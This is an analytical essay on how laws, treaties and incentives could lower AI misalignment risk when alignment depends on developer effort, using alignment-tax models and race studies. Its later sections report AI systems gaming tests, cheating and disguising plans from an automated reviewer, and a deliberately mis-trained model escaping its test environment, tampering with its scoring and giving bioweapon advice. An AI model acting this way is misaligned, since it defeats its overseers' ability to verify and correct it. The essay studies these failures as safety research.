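# Governance as a way to reduce AI misalignment risk when alignment depends on effort

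## What does it mean for misalignment risk to depend on effort?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers and users intend. This is separate from how good the system is at doing it. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle has made an ordinary error, but a coding system that games the tests so that its broken program passes is trying to do something its developers and users didn't intend. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did this.

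Misalignment risk is the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended, including the loss of human control over them. Systems that game tests are a nuisance, but the fear is about far more capable systems, whose errors and deceptions people might not be able to spot. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the situation to chess, where a novice has great trouble seeing a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily sees a novice's. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a system does what its user intends and the user intends harm.

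To align a system, developers have to look for bad behaviour, find its cause and retrain, and sometimes they have to accept a slower or less capable product. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Suppose a company could have a system ready in twelve months if it ignored alignment, and in fifteen if it aligned the system. The tax is then three months, plus the wages and computing for those months. A developer's willingness to pay is the largest tax it will accept before it releases or scales up the system anyway. If this company's willingness to pay is one month, it ships an unaligned system, although two more months of work would have produced an aligned one.

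Anthropic faced a choice of roughly this kind in 2022. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed, so it gave up part of its lead by waiting. Anthropic also worried that showing what frontier systems could do would speed up other developers, so the length of the delay doesn't measure how much effort it took to align Claude. But it still faced the ordinary decision of how to use the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

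### Easy, middle and hard

How much such decisions matter for catastrophe depends on how much work alignment takes, and nobody knows that. In the easy case, the risk from a new system is low however little effort its developer makes, because alignment takes almost no extra work. In the middle case, the risk starts high and falls as effort rises, perhaps smoothly, perhaps only after a long stretch in which nothing seems to help. In the hard case, the risk stays high for any amount of effort that people could realistically make, and the only way to avoid it is not to build the system. Misalignment risk depends on effort if a realistic increase in effort would reduce it at some point.

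The division into three goes back at least to Anthropic's statement of March 2023. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques were largely sufficient, and the main dangers were misuse and economic upheaval. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was possible or even plausible, and preventing it would take substantial scientific and engineering effort, but enough focused work could succeed. In its pessimistic scenarios, nobody could control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, it saw its job as gathering evidence that safety techniques do not work and raising the alarm. It also warned that the pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which makes the scheme harder to use.

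Chris Olah, one of the company's researchers, then publicly expressed the same idea as a scale of technical problems. Modest difficulty was like building a steam engine, great difficulty was like the Apollo programme, and near-hopeless difficulty was like solving P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divided this scale more finely. It defines each level by the technique that would suffice to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, and the techniques at higher levels build on those at lower levels.

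At level 1, systems do the commonsense version of whatever people ask. Level 2 requires reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system towards the answers that people rate highly. Level 3 adds feedback generated by AI, to cover cases that human raters miss. Watching how a system behaves is enough up to level 3. Above that level, Martin assumes, a capable system that earns perfect marks from its raters has probably learned to produce whatever raters like, which can differ from what they want. Levels 4 and 5 therefore require scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided. At level 5, AI systems help to invent these methods. Level 6 adds interpretability, the study of the computations inside a system, to catch deception that never shows in behaviour. At level 7, systems routinely evade interpretability too, and researchers must run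 risky experiments on systems they can still contain.

Beyond level 7, abilities increase so suddenly that such experiments become useless or unsafe. At level 8, researchers need a theory of how systems will generalise before building them. At level 9, they need a replacement for deep learning, and at level 10, alignment is impossible. Martin offers this order as a personal attempt, open to correction, and there seem to be large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

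The ladder complicates the simple picture in which risk falls as effort rises, because the effort has to be of the right kind. A level 3 technique applied to a level 6 problem will make the system look aligned for a while, and may make it more useful and easier to sell, while the real fault stays hidden. The level required can also change. In 2023 Martin placed practice at the leading companies between levels 2 and 3, and thought this was plausibly all that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, required. A successor might need level 5. On this view, alignment depends on keeping the available techniques ahead of what the newest systems require.

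Two people can also agree on every technical fact and still disagree about how much effort is enough, because they mean different things by "aligned well enough". On a strict reading, a technique must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. On a looser one, which Martin also sets out, it only has to work on a system that can then reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research itself. Leike takes the looser reading. He writes that aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, may turn out to be extremely difficult, but that people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it.

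A more recent post, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, calls the middle case "tractable alignment". In this case things go badly if everyone carries on as usual, but targeted research, plausible new policy and unusual (though not heroic) concern for safety inside the companies can together prevent catastrophe. The post is a weak authority, since LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, but it usefully divides the easy case into three. Alignment might come "by default" because intelligence itself tends towards good behaviour, because companies want to keep their customers, or because commercial motives are enough when combined with ordinary public pressure and regulation.

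Only the claim about intelligence says that alignment takes almost no extra effort. The other two allow that it may take more, and predict that developers will make the effort without special prompting. That prediction is about how companies and governments will behave, so it belongs on a different scale from Martin's, which measures only technical difficulty. For example, someone who thinks that alignment takes an afternoon is optimistic about the technology, while someone who thinks that it takes three months and that every company will gladly spend that time is optimistic about people.

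### What nature sets and what people do

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, draws this distinction in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. It includes which kinds of training lead systems to scheme against their developers, which errors in the training signal cause which kinds of misalignment, and how much competitiveness a developer gives up by keeping an AI system's reasoning readable to people. People are uncertain about these facts and cannot change them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that a civilization would get through without losing control of AI, and it depends much more on people's choices.

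The alignment tax involves both profiles. The competitive disadvantage of keeping a model's reasoning readable is a fact about the technology, so it belongs to the problem profile, while a company's choice to accept that disadvantage belongs to the competence profile. Research also belongs to the competence profile because it can find less burdensome solutions, which lower the tax a developer actually faces over time without changing how hard the problem is.

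Carlsmith counts two outcomes as avoiding failure. In "victory", people keep control and gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In "costly non-failure", they keep control by giving up some of those benefits, most obviously by not building it. A civilization can therefore survive even the hard case, provided it recognises the hard case and stops.

The overall chance of failure follows from the two profiles together. For each possible problem profile, take the probability that it is the true one and multiply it by the probability of avoiding failure if it is. Add up the results and subtract the sum from one:

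$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - \sum_i P(\text{profile}_i)\; P(\text{no failure} \mid \text{profile}_i)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the easy case has a probability of 30%, the middle case 50% and the hard case 20%, and that the chances of avoiding failure in them are 98%, 50% and 5%. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then 0.294 + 0.25 + 0.01, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of failure. If developers take more care and raise the chance of avoiding failure in the middle case from 50% to 70%, the overall risk falls to about 35%, even though alignment is just as difficult as before. Perfect conduct in the easy case would lower the original risk by less than one percentage point, because the chance of avoiding failure there is already 98%. Raising the chance in the hard case by 20 points would lower the original risk by four points, and that improvement would have to come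 mostly from a better ability to stop.

The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each case. If the middle case has a probability of 10%, the same extra care is worth two percentage points instead of ten. Anyone who claims that effort matters a great deal is therefore claiming both that the middle case is reasonably likely and that more effort would change what happens in it. Carlsmith's practical rule is to improve competence wherever additional work does the most good, without insisting on safety under every conceivable problem profile. A field that accepted nothing short of mathematical proof of safety might neglect cruder methods that would have worked. He also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and objects to plans that amount to accepting death if it is. He concedes that sorting problems along one line from easy to hard is a simplification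 with drawbacks, because a strategy that suits one profile may do little for another of similar difficulty.

Competence can fall short even when a developer fully understands the danger. One reason is race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Carlsmith writes that each developer may worry that another will gain power or a market advantage, which gives each a reason to take greater risks, and that the problem worsens as the number of developers grows. Even if one company is cautious, the others may still take those risks.

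Institutional competence is the ability of companies and governments to notice danger, decide well and carry out their decisions. They can lack it even when they have no rivals. Warnings may never reach the person who decides, or a board may approve a delay that engineers then use to work on the wrong problem. Carlsmith's broader category of "backdrop capacity" includes the quality of a society's institutions and public debate and its ability to settle conflicts.

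Suppose that aligning a certain system takes six months of well-directed work. One developer knows this but spends only two months because a competitor is about to launch. Another spends eight months, but uses four of them to make a warning sign disappear from the test results without fixing its cause. Neither gets an aligned system. Less competitive pressure would help the first developer, but it would do little for the second, which needs better tests and people who can interpret them.

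Such mistakes can be fatal even when alignment is easy. Martin's main concerns at the bottom of the ladder include institutional mistakes that lead to failure on technically easy problems, along with misuse and unusually reckless developers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people could still fail in the steam-engine world, but he doesn't expect it and calls it a particularly embarrassing way to fail.

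### Who holds which view

The alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso states the easy view clearly in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He says he is fairly, though not fully, convinced of it. He thinks language models have become better at following their developers' intent as training has intensified, and that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He still wants developers to take the obvious precautions and watch for signs of trouble. *Senses of Alignment By Default* adds the psychologist Steven Pinker, who appears to regard misalignment as a largely unfounded worry, and the policy writer Dean Ball and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, whom it places among those who trust commercial incentives. The post presents these as guesses about their views.

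The middle view includes a range of opinions. Leike, near the optimistic end, writes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but that developers still have to do the work and may not have much time if AI starts to speed up AI research. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models have also been better aligned, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Hubinger is more pessimistic. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but that the Apollo level of difficulty remains very possible because the problems that would make alignment hard have mostly not arrived yet. He is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level but thinks the truth could be close to it. Leike and Hubinger both work for a company whose business would make little sense if the hard case were known to be true,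 which is a reason to rely more on their arguments than on their positions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing research group in Berkeley, is the best-known group that holds the hard view. According to its January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith cites, its leaders Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. As he understands their plan, the first step is political, a worldwide pause in AI development. Work on enhancing human intelligence would follow, so that more capable people can take up the problem later. This view stops short of Martin's level 10, because Soares and Yudkowsky think alignment is beyond people at their current ability, working in the time that an unrestrained industry would leave them.

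## How can a law or a treaty count as work on alignment?

A law contains no training method, and nobody can use a treaty to find a fault in a neural network. But both can change how long a company works on a system before releasing it, how many people look for faults, and what happens when one of them finds something. If alignment depends on that work, a rule that changes the work also changes the chance that the system ends up aligned. Written out, the argument runs:

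1. Over the range of effort that developers could realistically make, more well-directed effort lowers the chance that their AI systems are misaligned.
2. How much effort developers make, and how well they direct it, depends on their incentives and on institutional competence.
3. Governance interventions, meaning rules, incentives, agreements and institutions that change what developers do, can improve both.
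4. So governance interventions can lower misalignment risk, even if nobody discovers a new alignment technique.

The conclusion is that policy *can* lower the risk, which is a much weaker claim than that any particular law does. Even this conclusion follows only if the first and third premises are about the same kind of effort. Policy might raise a kind of effort that doesn't lower risk, even if other kinds do. For example, a law that made every developer write a thousand-page safety report would increase spending on safety, but the report might not change any training run.

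The first premise is the middle case of alignment difficulty, and the next section examines the evidence for it. The second would be false if developers already did all the alignment work worth doing, or if progress depended on a missing idea that more time and money would not help them find. There is reason to think that developers do less alignment work than is worthwhile. Krueger argued in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that safety is a common good and that it is expensive, for instance when it requires keeping a person involved in a system's decisions. A company that delays its product by three months to make it safer bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone on Earth, so it has too little reason to wait.

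*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three competing companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the prospects of all three, but each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Each also wants to reach the commercial prize first. In the main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule bound all three to the pace best for them jointly, they would take 69 months.

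These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the companies in the model choose to race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive would have to be to produce such a race, but cannot show that real companies face one that strong. Some behavioural evidence supports the direction of the effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The experiment used a simple game, so we can infer little from it about the size of the effect in real companies.

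Competing firms don't always race, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while outside safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do better by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A government might get firms to slow down there by making each confident that the other will, without changing their profits. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities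 for a while before deploying them, which supports disclosure rules.

The third premise depends on policies that improve safety, and some don't. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model of competing developers to study what happens when a government changes the price of computing power. Among similar developers, a higher price improves safety only if extra resources raise performance faster than they raise safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, and subsidizing a developer that is *much* more concerned about safety than its competitors typically reduces the risk. But subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it.

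### Getting the tax paid, or making it smaller

The idea that policy and technical research address the same problem is older than these models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already alignable. The other is to get developers to pay it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes this second response as being willing to bear the extra cost of waiting until a system is aligned. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* suggests this willingness could come from persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. Laws and treaties are mostly examples of this second response.

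Neither response is needed if the tax is zero, because nobody then has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If the tax is so high that aligning a system would make it useless, the choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

Between these extremes, the two responses can partly substitute for each other. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society could cope if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but that it probably couldn't if they were ten times less efficient. Modest pressure would be enough for a small gap, because engineers may prefer to work on projects they think are good for people, and regulators would only have to hinder unsafe projects slightly. With a tenfold gap, anyone using unsafe systems would grow so much faster than everyone else that even a few violators would soon matter. He calculates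 that a tenfold productivity advantage today would multiply its holder's share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. Only very tight controls could prevent this, and he doubts they are feasible.

Christiano thinks raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% of that of unsafe ones is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, because it brings the problem within reach of ordinary policy. The remaining 10% matters less, because policy can probably make up the difference. But better safety techniques alone may not be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, both firms keep racing at some levels of risk.

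Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who is married to Anthropic's president, puts standards and monitoring on the same list as alignment research. He calls the list a playbook rather than a plan because each item can help a little even when the others go badly, while a plan usually fails if one step fails. The other two items are building AI companies that are successful and careful, and protecting AI systems from theft.

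Karnofsky expects even a loose, voluntary standard to do some good. For example, several leading companies might promise not to deploy systems with certain dangerous abilities without strong assurances that the systems are aligned. They could find ways around the promise, but releasing a system that visibly fell short would bring bad publicity and make staff unhappy. The companies would then have a stronger motive to invest in alignment, and anyone who came up with a good method could expect to be paid for it. He concedes the serious danger that standards may hold back careful, law-abiding companies and let others overtake them.

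Carlsmith gives the most systematic version. In his account, the aim is to keep any developer from building a system more powerful than it can build safely. Three "security factors" help with this. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or pause development when safety requires it. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime safely with a heat lamp, look for it with a weak torch, or stand still until the way is clear.

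Alignment research mainly advances safety techniques, while a law that stops a company from training a larger system is a form of restraint. But policy can affect all three factors, since a government can pay for research, require tests or limit the supply of computing power. Carlsmith's examples of restraint range from a single company's caution to mutual commitments, state enforcement, protests and the withdrawal of investment. The factors also depend on one another. A regulator with the power to stop development needs to know when to use it, and even excellent tests do little for a company that can't act on a bad result.

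### A threshold model

The simplest way to see how policy can lower the risk without a new technique is to compare two quantities. Let $T$ be the alignment tax for a given system and $W$ the developer's willingness to pay. The developer aligns the system if $T$ is no greater than $W$, and otherwise releases it unaligned. The chance of failure is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(T > W)$$

The model converts every sacrifice a developer makes for alignment into months of delay, so that both quantities are on one scale. In practice, part of the sacrifice is lost performance, and some of that loss may be built into the technology. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) analyses this loss by treating safety and capability as directions in the space of an AI model's internal representations. On Young's assumptions, the amount of capability lost depends on the angle between the two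 directions, and none is lost if they are at right angles. A law can affect whether a company accepts the loss, even though it can't change the angle.

Suppose the best guess is that aligning a certain system has a 30% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking six months, and a 20% chance of taking 24 months, with a 20% chance that no amount of delay would be enough. The table compares a developer that will wait up to three months with the same developer after a policy has raised its limit to 12 months.

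| Tax ($T$) | Probability | Result if $W$ = 3 months | Result if $W$ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | aligned | aligned |
| 6 months | 0.3 | failure | aligned |
| 24 months | 0.2 | failure | failure |
| Unpayable | 0.2 | failure | failure |
| **Chance of failure** | | **0.7** | **0.4** |

The policy cuts the risk from 70% to 40% because the developer now does work it would otherwise have skipped. The technology and what researchers know at the start stay the same.

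All of the improvement comes from the case where the tax is six months. Raising the limit from three months to five would have achieved nothing, and raising it from six to 12 adds nothing. Real uncertainty would be spread more evenly, but an extra month of willingness would still be worth only as much as the chance that the tax falls within that month. Someone who thinks the tax is almost certainly under three months, or almost certainly over ten years, should expect very little from this policy.

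Raising the limit to 24 months would bring the risk down to 20%, and a longer finite limit would not reduce it further. But if alignment is impossible, a developer with no limit, who refuses to release the system until it is aligned, never releases it, and there is no catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this outcome a costly non-failure. The model can represent it because willingness to pay can include willingness to do without the system.

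One fixed tax is still too simple, since the work needed for a chatbot tells us little about the work needed for a system that runs a research laboratory. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, therefore lets the tax vary with capability. Some problems have a solution that engineers can keep applying at little cost, as fire-resistant materials solved much of the problem of burning buildings even for buildings much larger than anyone had planned. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new weaknesses. Most are a mixture. If $C$ stands for capability, the developer has to satisfy

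$$W(C) \geq T(C)$$

at every level of capability it reaches, so what counts is whether it can pay at the peak.

In another invented case, aligning four successive generations of AI takes one, two, ten and three months. The average is four months, so a company's policy of waiting up to six would seem more than enough for the first two generations, but it would fail at the third. A law imposing a flat six-month delay would make the company wait longer than necessary for the other three generations and would still be four months too short for the third.

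Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for how hard it is to coordinate. If safety never needs more than a thousandth of what goes into capabilities, coordination should be fairly easy, but if it needs a thousand times what goes into capabilities, the world would need "some very serious coordination". A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, especially if capability arrives in large jumps and nearly all new work has to go into safety for a while. It may be easier to win political support for handling a short peak than a long one. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, a policy's good record with today's systems is rather weak evidence that it is strong enough.

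Risk also doesn't drop to zero at an exact threshold. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might tolerate, showing how much safety work would keep the risk at that level as capabilities grow. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, and a little more work reduces the risk a lot. For AI the curves may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A legislature that settled on a particular amount of safety work would then have only a vague idea of how much risk remained.

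### Where the model is too kind to policy

The model counts every month equally, but a company can spend a month badly, like the developer described earlier that used half its time to make a warning sign disappear. Money is an even less reliable measure. In Gan's model, companies start by giving 5% of their computing power to safety research. A rule that forces all of them to give 25% makes safety knowledge accumulate only about 1.6 times as fast and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. With a common rule that limits how fast the companies develop more capable systems, the chance falls to 4.1%.

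That contrast depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing, so it continues as time passes, and the other half has diminishing returns. The true proportions are unknown. But there is good reason to expect time to matter separately from money, because some safety research can't start until a system with the relevant capabilities exists, and some takes people time to think through. A law that doubles the safety budget without changing the launch date may fund many researchers before the systems they need to study exist.

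Having several developers makes things worse. Go back to the first invented example, and imagine three companies that all build equally powerful systems and face the same tax. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, then the least patient company determines the risk:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(T > W_{\min})$$

A policy that raises two companies' limits to 12 months but leaves the third at three months doesn't reduce the risk, which stays at 70%. This explains why so many proposals would bind every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains AI at or near the highest capability reached. It also suggests that a government should shift its attention from companies that are already careful to the one that isn't.

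Taken literally, the formula is too pessimistic. A careful company can publish its methods, which lowers the tax for the others, and better-defended computer networks might contain a misaligned system before it does irreparable harm. In Gan's model, a single company's restraint also helps somewhat. When one company slows down, the others partly follow, so the industry gets part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Adding more companies makes each of them race harder.

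A developer can also be perfectly willing to pay and still not realise that it should. It doesn't see $T$. It sees test results, and it stops working on alignment when they look good enough. If $\hat{T}$ is its estimate of the tax, it will spend whichever is smaller, $\hat{T}$ or $W$, and failure occurs when

$$T > \min(\hat{T}, W)$$

Suppose misleading tests make the system look fine after two months. The developer releases it then, and the risk in the first example returns to 70%, even though the developer was willing to wait a year. A willingness to wait two years would make no difference, but a policy that improves testing, or gives outsiders the access to check it, could help.

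### If alignment is very easy, or very hard

Someone who thinks alignment is easy can accept all this and still see no use for a law. If alignment takes only an extra week, companies will do it anyway, because customers don't want systems that disobey them. The law then adds delay and paperwork without reducing misalignment risk. It may also do other damage, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

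Given its technical assumption, the objection is right. When the tax is certain to be below what every developer would accept anyway, policy that reduces it has no benefit in the model. But this has to hold for the most hurried developer and for future systems, and a low tax today doesn't establish either. Someone who is 90% confident in the easy case may still want policy for the other 10%, provided it isn't too burdensome if they're right. That favours measures that impose little burden when a system is easy to align, such as tests that trigger further requirements only when something looks wrong.

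The opposite objection is that more effort won't help because the problem is too hard for any effort people are likely to make. Christiano faced this objection in 2023, after he wrote about responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states what protections it will require as its systems become more dangerous and when it will pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that very good policies of this kind, effectively implemented, might cut risk by a factor of ten. The estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI, because he didn't think voluntary promises would achieve this reduction. He expected an enforced worldwide pause to reduce the risk further.

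A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* found the estimate wild. The commenter argued that most of the variation in outcomes comes from how hard alignment is, and that the effort it requires is unlikely to fall within the range people would make under roughly normal circumstances. On this view, a pause of a few years couldn't help nearly as much as Christiano claimed. At the time, the commenter forecast that even a strong international treaty would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. A note added in March 2026 withdraws that forecast.

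Christiano replied that circumstances would hardly be normal if governments had paused a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years over safety. He thought high effort could then be about a thousand times low effort, and that careful use of AI systems could add several more orders of magnitude. The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort had only about a 5% chance of changing the outcome, and later wrote that about 20% seemed reasonable. Even if alignment remained out of reach, Christiano saw a significant chance, perhaps 50%, that people who understood the danger well enough could delay building such systems for many years, long enough for other technologies or institutional changes to arrive.

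That last point is a different argument from the one this section began with. If no realistic amount of effort can align a system, the first premise is false, and policy can't reduce the risk by getting developers to work harder, though it can still do so by stopping them from building the system. The worldwide pause that Soares and Yudkowsky want is far more demanding than any testing requirement, but the two approaches require many of the same capabilities, since a state that can verify a two-year delay has most of what it needs to verify a ten-year one.

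How much the first route is likely to help depends on where alignment difficulty lies between those extremes. Christiano and his critic both relied on judgement about this. The critic called it their biggest disagreement and asked whether anyone knew of research on it.

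## Does more effort produce better aligned AI systems?

Nobody can settle that disagreement by experiment, because that would mean building dangerous systems with different amounts of care and comparing how often they cause catastrophes. On a smaller scale, researchers can take a model with a known fault, put a set amount of work into fixing it, and measure how much of the fault remains. They can also look at what developers did when safety and speed conflicted. Most of the useful evidence of both kinds dates from 2026.

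### Work on faults that people can measure

In one experiment, AI systems did the alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and got a score. It then shared the result with the other copies and started again.

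The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 40% to 70% of a perfect score has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method therefore couldn't score well by fixing only one narrow version of the fault.

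For all ten faults, the best score rose with more attempts. Chen and colleagues also kept one test per fault hidden from the automated researchers, and the leading method beat the untrained model on that test in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where another AI model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, these methods did better than the baseline for almost every fault. More work therefore reduced the faults, including in situations it hadn't directly targeted.

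The kind of work mattered too. When the automated researchers optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. Larger sets of training data didn't raise scores. In trials on sycophancy, removing the forum where the copies read one another's results reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey of earlier research reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these conditions was run only once, so luck could explain the differences. But they fit the idea that you can learn little from how much a developer spends on safety unless you also know how it organises the work.

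Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to devise methods. For all seven faults that the humans worked on, the best automated method beat the best human one, and it took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The difference in price is more informative. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while a human one costs $150 an hour. If fixing measurable faults becomes this cheap, developers will need less outside pressure to do it.

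For all ten faults, though, the models were worse at following detailed instructions after training, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The experiment had a rule against methods that damaged general ability, but the samples were so small that the rule would reliably catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Part of the alignment tax was therefore lost performance, which a developer would still have to accept after the research became cheap.

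A second trial was closer to real development. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a somewhat more capable model to work on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, scored 72%.

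Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced these scores, while the company's own training had to deal with many problems outside the ten. Optimising for an audit can produce similar scores on it without producing equally broad alignment. The scores therefore don't show that two and a half days of automated work achieves nearly everything that a large company's alignment programme does.

People also already knew how to test for all ten faults. Anthropic concedes in its summary of the research that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The ten faults are mostly near the bottom of Martin's ladder, where watching what a system does is enough to tell whether it is aligned. The experiment is good evidence that more effort improves alignment at that level, but much weaker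 evidence about systems that can hide their faults.

Extra effort could even be harmful at higher levels. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues describe how a research programme could produce results that look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned their next system. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if none of the AI researchers tries to sabotage the work, because alignment research includes many tasks with no clear measure of success.

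Chen and colleagues had clear measures, but they still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but a few involved trying to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that the experiment reported as a success. Such cheating would be harder to catch if people had to judge the quality of the research by reading it.

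### What careless training does

Researchers can also test what care achieves by deliberately leaving it out. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task in an artificial environment and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If a flaw in the environment lets the model score well without doing the task, training strengthens cheating.

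Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model that the company trained on 80 real environments it knew to be open to cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. It was willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree.

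This experiment is the closest thing available to a controlled comparison between more and less care, because the starting model was the same and only the later training differed. However, it tested an extreme case. All 80 environments were flawed, whereas a careless company would have a mixture of good and bad ones. When Anthropic reviewed its own mixture in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over a tenth of the environments for problems of various kinds. The experiment therefore shows that neglect of this sort can produce a dangerous model, but it doesn't show how much worse a model gets if, say, 10% of its environments are flawed instead of 2%, which a regulator would want to know when deciding how much checking to require.

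The same document describes how hard the checking was. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that in a fraction of its training runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and returned flagged environments to use only after fixing them.

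The month-long freeze shows that Anthropic was willing to accept a delay for alignment. But some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Spending more on automated checks wouldn't have helped in those cases, since the checks had worked. Anthropic doesn't say why it was producing environments so quickly, so attributing the pace to competition would be a guess.

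The company suspects that its quality control prevented more serious incidents, and that gaps in it contributed to the incidents that occurred. The experiment with 80 flawed environments makes both claims plausible. But the company wants credit for its safety work, which both claims support, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

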